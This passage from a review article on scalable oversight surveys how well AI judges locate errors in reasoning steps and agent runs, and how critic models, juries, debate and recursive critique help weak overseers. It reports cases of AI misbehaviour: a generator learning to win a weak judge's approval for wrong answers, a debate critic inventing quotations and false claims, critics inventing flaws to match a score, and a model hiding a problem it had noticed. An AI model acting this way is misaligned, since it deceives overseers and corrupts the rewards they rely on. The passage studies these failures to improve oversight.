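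| gpt-oss-20B | 75.2% | 83.9% | 46.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

The judges did not give a separate verdict on each solution. The researchers counted a solution as rejected if the judge had flagged any step in it, so a judge could get credit for rejecting a flawed solution while objecting to the wrong line. The same labels also imply a location, namely the first step that the judge flagged. Combining the published rates shows how often the two came apart:

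| Judge | Flawed solutions rejected, of 158 | First flag on the right step | Rejections that flagged another step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 43% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 122 | 67 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 6 | 77% |

Some of these misplaced flags may be defensible, since experts often disagree about where an error is. But the share of misplaced flags rises steeply as the judges get worse, so most of them are probably mistakes. A weak judge's rejection is therefore some evidence that a solution is flawed, but poor evidence of where the flaw is. Process supervision based on these labels would often penalise a sound step or approve a flawed one.

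The weakest judges rarely rejected anything. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of sound steps and 90% of wrong ones. In one typical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation for a single input and then used it as if it held for all of them. The annotators caught this gap, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning it.

Signal-detection theory suggests that weak judges have some ability to find mistakes, although Pandit and colleagues conclude that they cannot find them. Llama-3.3-70B's rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9, far below GPT-5's 2.4 but well above zero. With an unbiased threshold, Llama's balanced accuracy on steps would be about 67% instead of 54%, and Claude Sonnet 4's would be 82% instead of 71%. These estimates assume that a judge's evidence for correct and incorrect steps follows bell curves of equal width, and nobody has shown that a prompt could shift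 the thresholds that far.

### Asking for every label first

Even when a developer wants only the first error, it may be better to ask for a label on every step and then locate the error from the labels. Pandit and colleagues tested both methods on 23 models. Labelling every step raised balanced accuracy for 19 models but balanced F1 for only 12. They suggest that labelling makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps models that can judge steps.

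The published rates suggest a different explanation, because the main benefit of labelling every step was fewer false alarms for most models. When they labelled every step, 19 of the 23 models accepted more of the correct solutions, but only 10 located more errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 81% of correct solutions, up from 52%, but located 81 errors, down from 83. GPT-5 improved on both measures, from 33 to 36 correct solutions accepted and from 99 to 107 errors located. Perhaps asking a model to find the first incorrect step makes it more likely to report one, even when the solution is correct.

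Tyen and colleagues got more false alarms when models went step by step, which a difference in setup may explain. Their models judged each step in a separate call, without seeing their earlier judgments or the rest of the solution, while Pandit and colleagues' models labelled all the steps in a single reply.

Longer reasoning also helped. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high increased its balanced F1 on steps from 61% to 75%. Majority voting over as many as 16 low-effort attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

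### Two readings to treat with care

When asked directly for the first error, gpt-oss-20B located it in 63 of the 158 solutions with errors and accepted 22 of the 42 correct ones, a balanced accuracy of 46%. This is below Pandit and colleagues' inflated guessing level of 50%, but a guesser that answered "no error" as often as the model and otherwise picked a step at random would have located only about eight of the errors.

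Balanced accuracy can also hide large differences between judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 83 errors and Llama-3.3-70B located two, yet Gemini's balanced accuracy was only 3 points higher. For scoring error location, reporting the two rates behind balanced accuracy is safer.

The other doubtful reading is that verifying is easier than solving. Pandit and colleagues had each of the three generators judge its own solutions, and for every problem they compared the share of steps the model wrote correctly with the share it judged correctly. The second share was nearly always higher, which they take as a reason to hope that a verifier can be less capable than the generator.

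But a judge that accepts every step already matches the first share exactly, because it is right about every sound step and wrong about every other. To beat it, a judge only has to catch more wrong steps than the number of sound steps it falsely flags. If s is the share of sound steps, the condition is

(1 − s) × TNR > s × (1 − TPR).

Llama-3.3-70B meets this condition on the collection as a whole. It judges 61% of the steps correctly, but calling every step sound would score 58%, and it catches only one wrong step in ten. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about whether a weak overseer could supervise a strong generator.

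### Locating an error and naming it

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, compared how well models label individual steps with how well they locate the first error, using material where the right answers are certain. A symbolic prover built chains of logical deduction. The researchers planted an error in one step, checked that it did not follow from the earlier steps, recomputed everything after it, and then turned the chains into ordinary prose. On 100 chains of seven to ten steps, Google's Gemini 3.1 labelled 94.1% of steps correctly but located the first error only 82.5% of the time. The figures were 86.6% and 57.5% for GPT-5, and 47.9% and 16.0% for GPT-4o.

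Chi and Wang infer that locating the first error takes more than classifying steps. Compounding mistakes could explain the gap between step accuracy and first-error accuracy equally well. To locate an error in the middle of a chain, a judge must classify about three or four steps correctly in a row. If its mistakes are independent, a judge that classifies 94.1% of steps correctly will get three in a row right 83% of the time, and one that classifies 86.6% correctly will get four in a row right 56% of the time. So classifying steps more accurately might be enough for a judge to find more first errors.

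*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asked judges to say whether a long solution was flawed and, if so, to describe the flaw rather than just give a step number. A Claude model then decided whether the description matched an expert's. The medical answers came from GPT-4, mostly on questions it had got wrong. For the science questions, experts revised flawed solutions to fool non-specialists.

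| Judge | Flawed medical answers rejected | Flaw named | Flawed science solutions rejected | Flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78% | 66% | 96% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 54% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 30% | 75% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 5% | 68% | 31% |

Judges again rejected many flawed solutions without identifying the flaw. On the science questions, this was partly because they readily rejected solutions whether or not they were correct. o3-mini accepted only 56% of the correct science solutions, although it had accepted all the correct medical answers. Weak judges can therefore reject too much as well as accept too much. How readily they reject depends on the material, so a threshold tuned on one subject may be wrong for another.

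Which error counts as first is also uncertain. Even a model shown both the correct and the flawed science solution described the same first error as the author only 74% of the time, so o3-mini's 62% is better than it looks. A single clinician rejected 44% of the flawed medical answers, fewer than every model except Llama 3.3 70B did.

Flaws were hardest to find when the conclusion was right. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments about whether a program worked. When an argument reached the wrong conclusion, o3-mini and human programmers each identified its flaw 60% of the time. When the conclusion was right but the reasoning was faulty, o3-mini identified the flaw 24% of the time and the programmers 26%. The low human figure may partly reflect disagreement about what counted as the flaw. But a wrong conclusion plausibly helps, because the reader then knows that the argument contains a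 flaw.

### Errors that show up late

A mistake can become visible several steps after it occurs, so an overseer may blame a later step, such as line 6 of solution A. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that judges who check each step only against the earlier ones tend to do this. They accept a plausible error and object only when its consequences become absurd.

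The method checks whether each step is supported by the earlier steps and whether it supports the next one. Where the answers conflict, it splits the passage into finer steps and checks again. It then lists up to five suspect steps, repairs them one at a time, and checks whether each repair removes the conflict.

A perfect judge would not need the second question, because a wrong step is by definition one that the earlier steps do not support. The method can therefore help only when the judge is imperfect, and it should help more when errors can carry through more steps. Results on an arithmetic task of adjustable depth fit this prediction. At the shallowest setting, the new method scored 98% and a forward-only method scored 99%. At the greatest depth, the new method scored 57% and the forward-only method scored 47%.

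On natural solutions to grade-school problems, the method raised the share of errors located by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. On medical reasoning, it raised that share by 8 to 15 points, but three of the four models also accepted 8 to 11 points fewer of the correct solutions. Those three may therefore have improved partly because they objected more often in general.

A model's written reasoning also may not be what produced its answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into models' reasoning on grade-school problems. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. A judge could therefore locate the false sum correctly and still be wrong to expect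 a wrong final answer. In unaltered reasoning, the same mismatch between conclusion and answer occurred in less than 2% of cases. Models seem to treat planted errors differently from their own, which matters because many tests of error location rely on planted errors.

### Failures of agents

An *agent* is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code. When it fails, developers want to know which action caused the failure, a problem called *failure attribution*. Runs are long, and finding that action can require expert knowledge. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or even hundreds of steps and says that labels for them are costly and often ambiguous.

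The first wrong step isn't always the right target, because an agent can recover from it, for example by noticing that it opened the wrong file and opening the right one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) therefore counts a step only if it was wrong given what came before, went uncorrected and contributed to the failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the *decisive error* as the earliest such step. To find it, an overseer has to judge whether each action was sound and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

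An early benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs with such labels. Models looked for the faulty step by reading each run whole, going through it step by step, or narrowing down the location by binary search. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), even leading models located the faulty step with very low accuracy. People can label simpler properties more consistently. *CatchBench* (2026) cites a collection of 1,000 runs in which annotators marked each step as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed on 89% of labels.

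Planting errors is an easier way to get labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted an error at one step, and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives good evidence that the labelled step caused the failure, which is hard to establish when an error occurs naturally.

But planted errors can leave traces unrelated to the mistake itself. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent played a text game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them. A simple classifier that used the words of one step at a time, and so could not compare steps, found it in all 311. An even simpler rule, picking the last step with written reasoning, was right in 310, because the procedure that inserted the error had left the agent's later steps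 without any reasoning.

Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels learned the shortcut and scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then added harmless reasoning after the error, which removed the clue without moving the mistake. The trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Choosing judges by the original scores alone would have meant picking the ones that were worst at checking.

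Another benchmark in the same audit mixes 108 planted failures with 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier each located 50.3% of the errors, but not the same ones:

| Judge | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 66% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |

The planted and natural failures also came from different kinds of task, which may account for some of the contrast. The tie still depends entirely on the mix of planted and natural failures, and GPT-4.1 would have been clearly ahead with more natural ones. An overseer will face natural errors in practice, so developers need to test it on natural errors, even though people have to label them by hand.

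## Saying what is wrong: critiques and critic models

A critique can expose the overseer's mistakes as well as the generator's. If an overseer rejects a solution without explanation, no one can check the rejection. Suppose it wrongly rejects solution B, in which 5k = 3(2k) − 7 becomes 5k = 6k − 7. If it also writes that the 3 should have multiplied the 7, a reader can see that the overseer misread the equation, since the 7 is outside the bracket, and dismiss the complaint.

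Finding and explaining a flaw takes more skill than giving a verdict, so researchers have trained models to write critiques. At first, the aim was for human labellers to only have to check the critiques.

### Help for human labellers

Saunders and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticise the summaries. The models learned from human examples of six related tasks:

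| Task | The model receives | It returns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | An answer |
| Judge the answer | Question, answer | Whether the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | Question, answer | A statement of a flaw |
| Judge the critique | Question, answer, critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful |
| Revise with a critique | Question, answer, critique | A new answer |
| Revise without one | Question, answer | A new answer |

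In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

The researchers then asked labellers to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. The labellers with help found about 50% more flaws. On model-written summaries, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for labellers working alone, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

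To test whether labellers were simply accepting bad suggestions, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and then judge other people's critiques of them. Assisted labellers found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. The summaries' writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones valid, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. But people can judge these summaries in ten minutes or less, and the result may not carry over to work they can't judge unaided.

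### Flaws a model can detect but not state

If a model detects a flaw but never mentions it, the labeller gets no help with that flaw. To measure how common this is, Saunders and colleagues used a model's yes-or-no judgments and, separately, its critiques to choose the better of two answers the model had written.

The *generator* score is the average quality of a single answer. The *discriminator* score is the average quality of the answers kept when the model sees two and picks the one it thinks is less likely to be flawed. The *critique* score is the average quality of the answers kept when the choice is based on the model's critiques. The model must critique both answers, even if it sees nothing wrong. A person or a program then rates the severity of each stated flaw, counting an invalid critique as no flaw, and keeps the answer with the less severe flaw. The *discriminator-critique gap*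 is the discriminator score minus the critique score.

If solution A has a mistake in line 5 and solution B is correct, a discriminator could pick B merely because A looks slightly odd. A critic would have to state the mistake in A. Any complaint it made up about B would not count against B, so B would win.

One way to express these scores is as the chosen answer's win rate against the first of the two answers, with a tie counting as half a win. Random choice scores 50%. Even perfect choice scores only 75%, because the first answer is the better one half the time, and choosing it counts as a tie.

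The gap differed by task:

| Task | What a critique must state | Discriminator score |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A flaw that people consider valid | Higher than critique |
| 3-SAT: find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause that the values fail to satisfy | Higher than critique |
| Addition of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Lower than critique |
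| RACE: several reading questions about a passage | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Lower than critique |

A model can do better at stating flaws than at detecting them because the critique method doesn't penalize false guesses. If a critic guesses that a correct digit is wrong, the checker discards the guess, but a discriminator that wrongly suspects a correct answer may throw that answer away. On RACE, the models could almost always name the wrongly answered question when there was one, but they found it harder to tell whether there was one.

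Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of summaries, even of their own, which were harder to fault. But their critiques still lagged behind their yes-or-no judgments, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest.

This suggests that models identify flaws they don't state, although there are other explanations. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and expect a flaw without having found one. Style can't explain the gap in 3-SAT, but a model could still judge that the values are probably wrong without identifying which clause fails. Training a model to disclose more would help only if it had identified the flaw.

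Later models sometimes identify a flaw but leave it out of their answer. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gave models problems with contradictory conditions. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 identified in its private reasoning that a problem gave two incompatible amounts of yarn, then chose one and answered without mentioning the conflict. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini behaved similarly. Because the flaw is already identified in the written reasoning, a developer could close this part of the gap by rewarding models for reporting such flaws in their answers.

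Phan and colleagues found signs that models can detect errors without mentioning them in their text. The DeepSeek-R1 models they tested often gave the right answer despite a planted false sum, but openly corrected the sum in fewer than 6% of cases. The researchers measured how the network's average internal activity differed between runs with and without planted errors, as the model wrote a correct final answer. Adding this difference to the network's activity made models better at finding mistakes in other tests, and subtracting it made them worse. The models therefore already had at least some ability to detect errors that ordinary prompting had not brought out.

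### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) moved from critiquing summaries to critiquing code, and from imitating human critiques to reinforcement learning. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reads a question and a program, quotes parts of the program, and comments on what is wrong with them.

To train a critic this way, people have to say which critiques are better, which is hard if they don't know what is wrong with the program. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the bug as if reporting it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside that description. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings,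 then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score highly under that model.

The inserted bugs seem to have been essential. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each program. When prompted to write a critique, ordinary ChatGPT also caught far more than the contractors. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

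People preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The alternatives were human critiques according to the paper's abstract, but ChatGPT's critiques according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*. A person had already caught these bugs, so they were probably easier to find than most.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

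The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of the "flawless" answers, contractors would have confirmed problems in 6% of the total, the same as without a critic. The critic would still have saved work by directing contractors to the answers most likely to be bad. Some contractors may also have accepted complaints they should have dismissed.

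### Missed flaws and invented ones

A critic can miss real flaws or complain about flaws that don't exist. *Recall* is the share of real flaws that the critic finds, and *precision* is the share of its complaints that are sound. A critic can raise its recall by writing more comments, but a longer list will usually also contain more invented flaws and trivial complaints.

McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that controls this trade-off. It makes the critic start a new comment by quoting part of the program, samples several continuations, and keeps those the reward model scores highest. After four rounds, it adds a bonus for each comment to the reward model's score and picks the critique with the highest total from 28 candidates. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also report more that don't exist.

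Contractors working with CriticGPT balanced thoroughness against false or trivial complaints better than the model could alone. Their critiques were about as thorough as the model's and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than the critiques of contractors who worked without it. They started from the model's critique, often deleted comments, and less often added their own. Suppose a critic writes six comments, three of them sound. If the contractor deletes two of the unsound comments, precision rises from 50% to 75% and recall stays the same. Checking a specific complaint is usually easier than finding a bug, so the contractors could filter critiques that they could not have written.

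The best balance depends on what the critique is for. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later code reviewer at OpenAI that can search a whole code base and run programs. It posts a comment only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If P is the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves when correct, V the cost of checking it and F the harm done by a false alarm, the condition is

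P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0, or P > (V + F)/(S + F).

If checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of harm, a bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting when the chance that it is real is at least about 21%, compared with 75% for a bug that would waste 10 minutes.

The team prioritized precision for this reviewer because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. When checking code during training, though, the team accepts more false alarms to catch more errors. The reviewer also found a larger share of known problems in human-written code than in code by OpenAI's own model, and cutting its reasoning budget reduced its performance more on the model's code.

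Automatic code reviewers still miss most known problems. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into tests that a program passes only if the problem is fixed. A coding model then revised each program using an automatic reviewer's comments. The reviewers, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, identified only about 40% of the problems. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught about a third of known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist wrote useful comments 78% of the time but caught only 8% of the defects, so a reviewer can seem reliable to its users while missing most of them.

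*OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own system, which discards comments that the changed code contradicts, with Claude Code running on different models:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own system, various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.8 Opus | 16% | 13% |

These tests count a comment as correct only if it matches a problem on a list, and the list may be incomplete, so a reviewer with a precision of 8% did not necessarily invent the other 92% of its complaints. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 unmatched complaints from a system that looks for unstated limitations in scientific papers. Of these, 13 were factually wrong and 20 repeated limitations that the paper under review had already admitted. The other 67 were sound or plausible, although the system's own developers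 classified them. The share of invented complaints can therefore be much lower than precision suggests, and measuring it requires someone to check the unmatched ones.

Some invented flaws come from unfamiliar conventions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that models often treat harmless specialist notation as an error. Other invented flaws result from how developers train the critic.

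### Rewarding a critic for the right reasons

The simplest way to train a critic by reinforcement is to reward it for reaching the right verdict, but then the critic has no reason to describe the flaw truthfully. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) faced this problem when training a model to read a proof, list its flaws and give a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward for the score was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is an expert's score. If a proof deserves 0, a critic that invents a flaw and gives 0 receives the full reward.

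The researchers therefore had experts grade the critiques themselves and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to do the same. It checks whether the stated flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with an entirely invented flaw gets no reward. On held-out proofs, the average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

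The unchanged accuracy shows that a correct score is little evidence of a sound explanation. The rise to 0.96 is weaker evidence, because the meta-verifier assigned those grades and the critic was trained to score well on them. The critic could have learned to describe flaws that this model accepts. However, the researchers report that human experts agreed well with labels that the two models later produced together.

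Another way to train a critic is to reward it when its critiques lead to better answers. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) has a model revise its answer after reading the critique, and rewards the critic according to how much a judge prefers the revised answers, so no one has to grade the critique directly. *RefCritic* (2025) trains critics that reason at length before answering, and rewards them for both correct verdicts and successful revisions. Imitating good critiques was not enough to make these critics thorough, but reinforcement learning improved them further. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains the same two abilities in sequence, starting with telling right answers from wrong ones.

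However, a successful revision doesn't prove that the critique was true. A false complaint may make the generator reread its work and notice a different mistake, and a critic that can solve the problem could supply the answer. These rewards are therefore better suited to a developer who wants better answers than to an overseer who needs to know what was wrong.

Critics can also learn from labels on individual steps. *DeepCritic* (2025) first has a large model criticise each step, criticise its own criticism, and merge the two into a longer critique. A smaller critic learns to imitate these critiques and is then trained with reinforcement learning on step labels. Rewarding the critic for objecting to the right step penalises some invented flaws, but the critic can still give the wrong reason for its objection.

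Human critiques remain useful in small numbers. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained a reward model on 60,000 comparisons and varied how many came with a human critique, from none to 12,000. The reward model improved with more critiques, and even the smaller sets helped. The method turns the critiques into criteria that the reward model can also apply to comparisons that have no critique.

### Juries that must cite a step

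*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines several existing critics instead of training a better one. Each critic reads a solution independently and lists the flaws it finds. For each flaw, it must cite the step, explain what is wrong, rate how serious the flaw is and quote the text as evidence. It is also instructed to rewrite any complaint that could apply unchanged to a different problem.

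One juror objected to a step in an olympiad proof claiming that every root of a certain equation, other than 1, had absolute value less than 1. The juror said that in the simplest case the equation factors as (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0, which has the root −2. Someone who cannot follow the rest of the proof can check this by substituting −2 into the equation.

To produce a joint list, either one model merges the jurors' complaints, or the jurors argue in turns under a moderator that sees the discussion but not the problem or the solution. The researchers hid the solution so that the moderator would not become an extra juror with control over who speaks, but they did not test whether this helped.

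They tested the juries on Pandit and colleagues' olympiad proofs:

| Judge | Balanced F1 on steps |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, best of three jurors alone | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 74% |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, merged | 80% |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, after discussion | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 84% |
| Five models including GPT-5.4, after discussion | 84% |

The gpt-oss-120b jury cost $12 to run on the whole collection after discussion, compared with $79 for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement came from higher recall, because each copy found flaws the others missed. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from a jury, apparently because the other models rarely found anything it had not.

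Majority voting did much worse than discussion. Jurors seldom cite the same step, so voting discards many real flaws, and recall fell to between 38% and 63% across the juries. Keeping every complaint captured most of the benefit, and beat discussion for two of the six juries. Discussion produces a shorter list with duplicates and contradictions removed, which should be easier for a person to check. The test can't confirm this because it scores only the steps the jury cites, not the explanations.

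A separate experiment tested whether the explanations are worth having. Nvidia's nemotron-3-super wrote 64 solutions to each of 30 competition problems, and a jury found flaws in 877 of the 1,920. The jury caught 97% of the solutions with wrong answers but also objected to a third of those with right answers, some of which probably did contain bad reasoning. The model then tried the 877 again, either with only the cited steps or with the explanations and severity ratings as well:

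| Feedback | Right after retry | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited steps only | 71.2% | 146 of 372 | 27 of 505 |
| Steps, explanation and severity | 76.2% | 181 of 372 | 18 of 505 |

Before retrying, the model was right on 57.6% of these solutions. Some of the increase to 71.2% may come just from retrying, but the further 5 points come from the explanations and severity ratings, since the cited steps were the same. Tyen and colleagues showed that an error's location alone can help a generator correct itself, and this result suggests that adding a reason helps more. But the 877 solutions cover at most 30 problems, so the size of the benefit is less certain than the number of solutions suggests.

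### Does training with critiques improve the final model?

McAleese and colleagues assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, training on their ratings will produce a model that writes better code. They did not test this because it would have meant training separate models with and without the critic's help. They noted that the assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce consistent biases of its own. Later work has tested versions of this assumption in which models do all the judging.

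In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answer, which the larger model then revised. On 60 competition problems, of which the critic alone solved 40%, revision raised the larger model's accuracy from 72% to 75%, or two more problems. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions and from 62% to 72% on a test of following instructions.

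It is unclear how much of this gain came from the critiques, because the model without a critic had no chance to revise its answers. On the instruction test, the researchers also tried critiques selected because they had led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. At least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 78% of the tasks without revision, 88% with these bad critiques and 91% with ordinary ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from revising, regardless of the critique's content. On the science questions, the success rate was 84% without revision, 83% with bad critiques and 90% with ordinary ones, so the content mattered more there.

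In their work on summaries, Saunders and colleagues had included the missing comparison between revising with a critique and revising without one. Critiques led to better revisions only when the model sampled several and used the one it judged most helpful. Sampling several revisions without critiques and keeping the best appeared to work better still.

Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model to answer as it would after reading a critique. The training minimises the difference between the model's next-word predictions with and without the critique. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On the science questions it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the last round of training.

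The method keeps only critiques that are relevant and lead to a correct revision, so someone has to know the correct answers. The small critic could not have done that filtering itself, and a developer who has the answers could train on them directly. The experiment shows that a weak critic's comments can contain useful guidance, but it doesn't show how to select the good ones when no one can check the result.

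Shao and colleagues trained a generator without answer keys, using their critic's scores of its proofs as the reward. They also rewarded the generator for criticising its own proofs honestly. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Experts who graded the finished system's proofs found that it fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result is good evidence that a trained critic can supply a useful reward, but it does not show how much the check for invented flaws contributed.

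The most direct test comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the basic version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the generator's reward. In the version with a critic, a second copy of the generator argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted. The critic received the remaining share of the reward, so it gained whenever the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results:

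| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of an answer key. It made a bigger difference later in training, when accuracy with the judge alone fell as the generator learned to win approval for wrong answers. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

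The critic did not become more honest, however. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It was rewarded only for rejections. It pointed out steps the generator had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Even so, the weakened judge performed better with the critic than without it, and better still when the generator could reply.

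The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The limit prevented this, but it also leaves a critic little room to explain a subtle error.

In a final experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train one critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect and another to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The first learned to classify accurately, but the second improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or because its votes were too erratic to learn from. A critic can therefore classify solutions correctly and still fail to convince the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a similar limit without any training. A critic helped only if it could classify solutions better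 than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

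## Judging critiques and arguments instead of solutions

An overseer who can't judge a solution may still be able to judge a critique of it. If the critique is also too hard to judge, a second critic could criticise it, and the overseer could judge the second critique instead. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work, and that the same holds at every further level. They compare this process to a manager reviewing subordinates' assessments without going through all the details.

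### When a critique is easy to judge

The argument for the first hypothesis is that an overseer who has a critique knows where to look. An overseer has to check six lines to accept solution A, but only one multiplication to accept the critique of line 5. In a 200-line proof, the difference would be much larger.

Judging a critique works well when the critique is true and comes with something to check, such as a counterexample. A false critique of a sound step is harder to judge. Suppose a critic objects that line 80 of a proof swaps two limits without justification. If the swap is legitimate, the overseer can dismiss the objection only by working out why, which is the same work as checking line 80. A critique that reports no flaws is harder still, because the overseer would have to read the whole solution to know whether the critic had missed something.

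Saunders and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory to show what further levels could achieve in principle. The overseer can make only quick checks, while the models can find any answer or critique that exists. An overseer that judges answers directly can handle problems of the form "there is an answer x that passes my check". One that judges critiques can handle a larger class:

there is an answer x such that, for every critique y, my check shows that y fails.

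A critic of critics adds another "there is", and each further level of critics moves one level up the polynomial hierarchy. Each level probably covers more problems than the one below, although no one has proved this. The overseer's check stays quick at every level, so the method can be useful as long as judging doesn't get harder. But the analogy assumes that the critics find every flaw and that the overseer can recognise each flaw once a critic has stated it.

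### Recursive critiques by people

Wen and colleagues tested their hypotheses on 32 people with bachelor's degrees, using 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique comparing them, and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants read the question, both answers and two critiques, then wrote a critique of the critiques and gave their own answer.

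In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. A further level of critique, tested in two subjects, raised accuracy to 94% in mathematics and from 61% to 67% in English.

A critique of critiques uses the work of five people, however: two who answer, two who criticise the answers, and one who criticises the critiques. The researchers therefore also tried spending the same effort on a majority vote, either among five answers or among three critiques of the same two answers:

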